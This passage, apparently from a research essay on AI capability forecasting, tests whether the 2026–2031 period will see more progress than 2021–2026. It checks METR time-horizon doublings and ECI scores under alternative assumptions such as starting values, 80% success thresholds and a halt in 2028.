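| None (fitted trend) | 8.6 | 10.5 months | 10.5 | 15.9 |
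| Start from GPT-2 at 2.4 seconds | 10.6 | 6.9 months | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| Start from GPT-2 at 12 seconds | 8.2 | 11.5 months | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| Count 2025 in the earlier period | 11.1 | 5.7 months | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| Use 80% success | 8.8 | 9.1 months | 10.3 | 16.7 |

The 12-second figure accounts for how METR timed its shortest tasks. The result at the recent pace would reverse only if GPT-2's horizon were about six hundredths of a second, which is implausible.

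Counting 2025 in the earlier period matters more. The periods then run from January 2021 to January 2026 and from January 2026 to January 2031. The earlier period gains the roughly three doublings of 2025 and loses only the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which is smaller. The later period still has much more progress at the recent pace, but it now has less if the doubling time returns to seven months.

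The 80% row starts with GPT-3, at about 2 seconds, because METR's figure for GPT-2 rounds to zero. The March 2025 figure of 15 minutes is an assumed value, a quarter of the 50% horizon. The row ends with Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours. Short stretches of this series can mislead. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 80% horizons of 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of a quarter, while the 50% horizon rose by half over the same period. But from o3 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled in less than four months on average.

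A complete stop in January 2028 could reverse the result. The later period would end with 8.6 doublings, which equals the earlier period's count on the fitted trend but is two fewer than its count from METR's values. On the ECI, the later period would finish with about 44 points, against 46 for the earlier one. If progress stopped after August 2028, the later period would still be ahead on either count of doublings. If progress slowed rather than stopped, with the horizon doubling only once a year from January 2028, the later period would still finish just ahead, with 10.8 doublings.

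Excluding the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy for AI, strongly favors the later period. That stretch accounts for 3.9 of the earlier period's doublings. Without it, the earlier period has 4.7 doublings by the fitted trend, which the later period has already matched. By METR's values the earlier period still has 6.7, and AI would need only two more doublings by March 2030 to match that. This is the largest correction their result could justify, because difficulty did rise slightly over that stretch.

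None of these checks covers ordinary work, and nobody has comparable measurements of it from 2020 or early 2025. In March 2025, the 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 15 minutes. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, but the lower figure doesn't show that AI got worse, because the work is different.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The weaker models of 2020 and 2025 would presumably have failed too. On a pass-or-fail test like this, the earlier period made no measurable progress, so the later period would show more progress as soon as one model passed.
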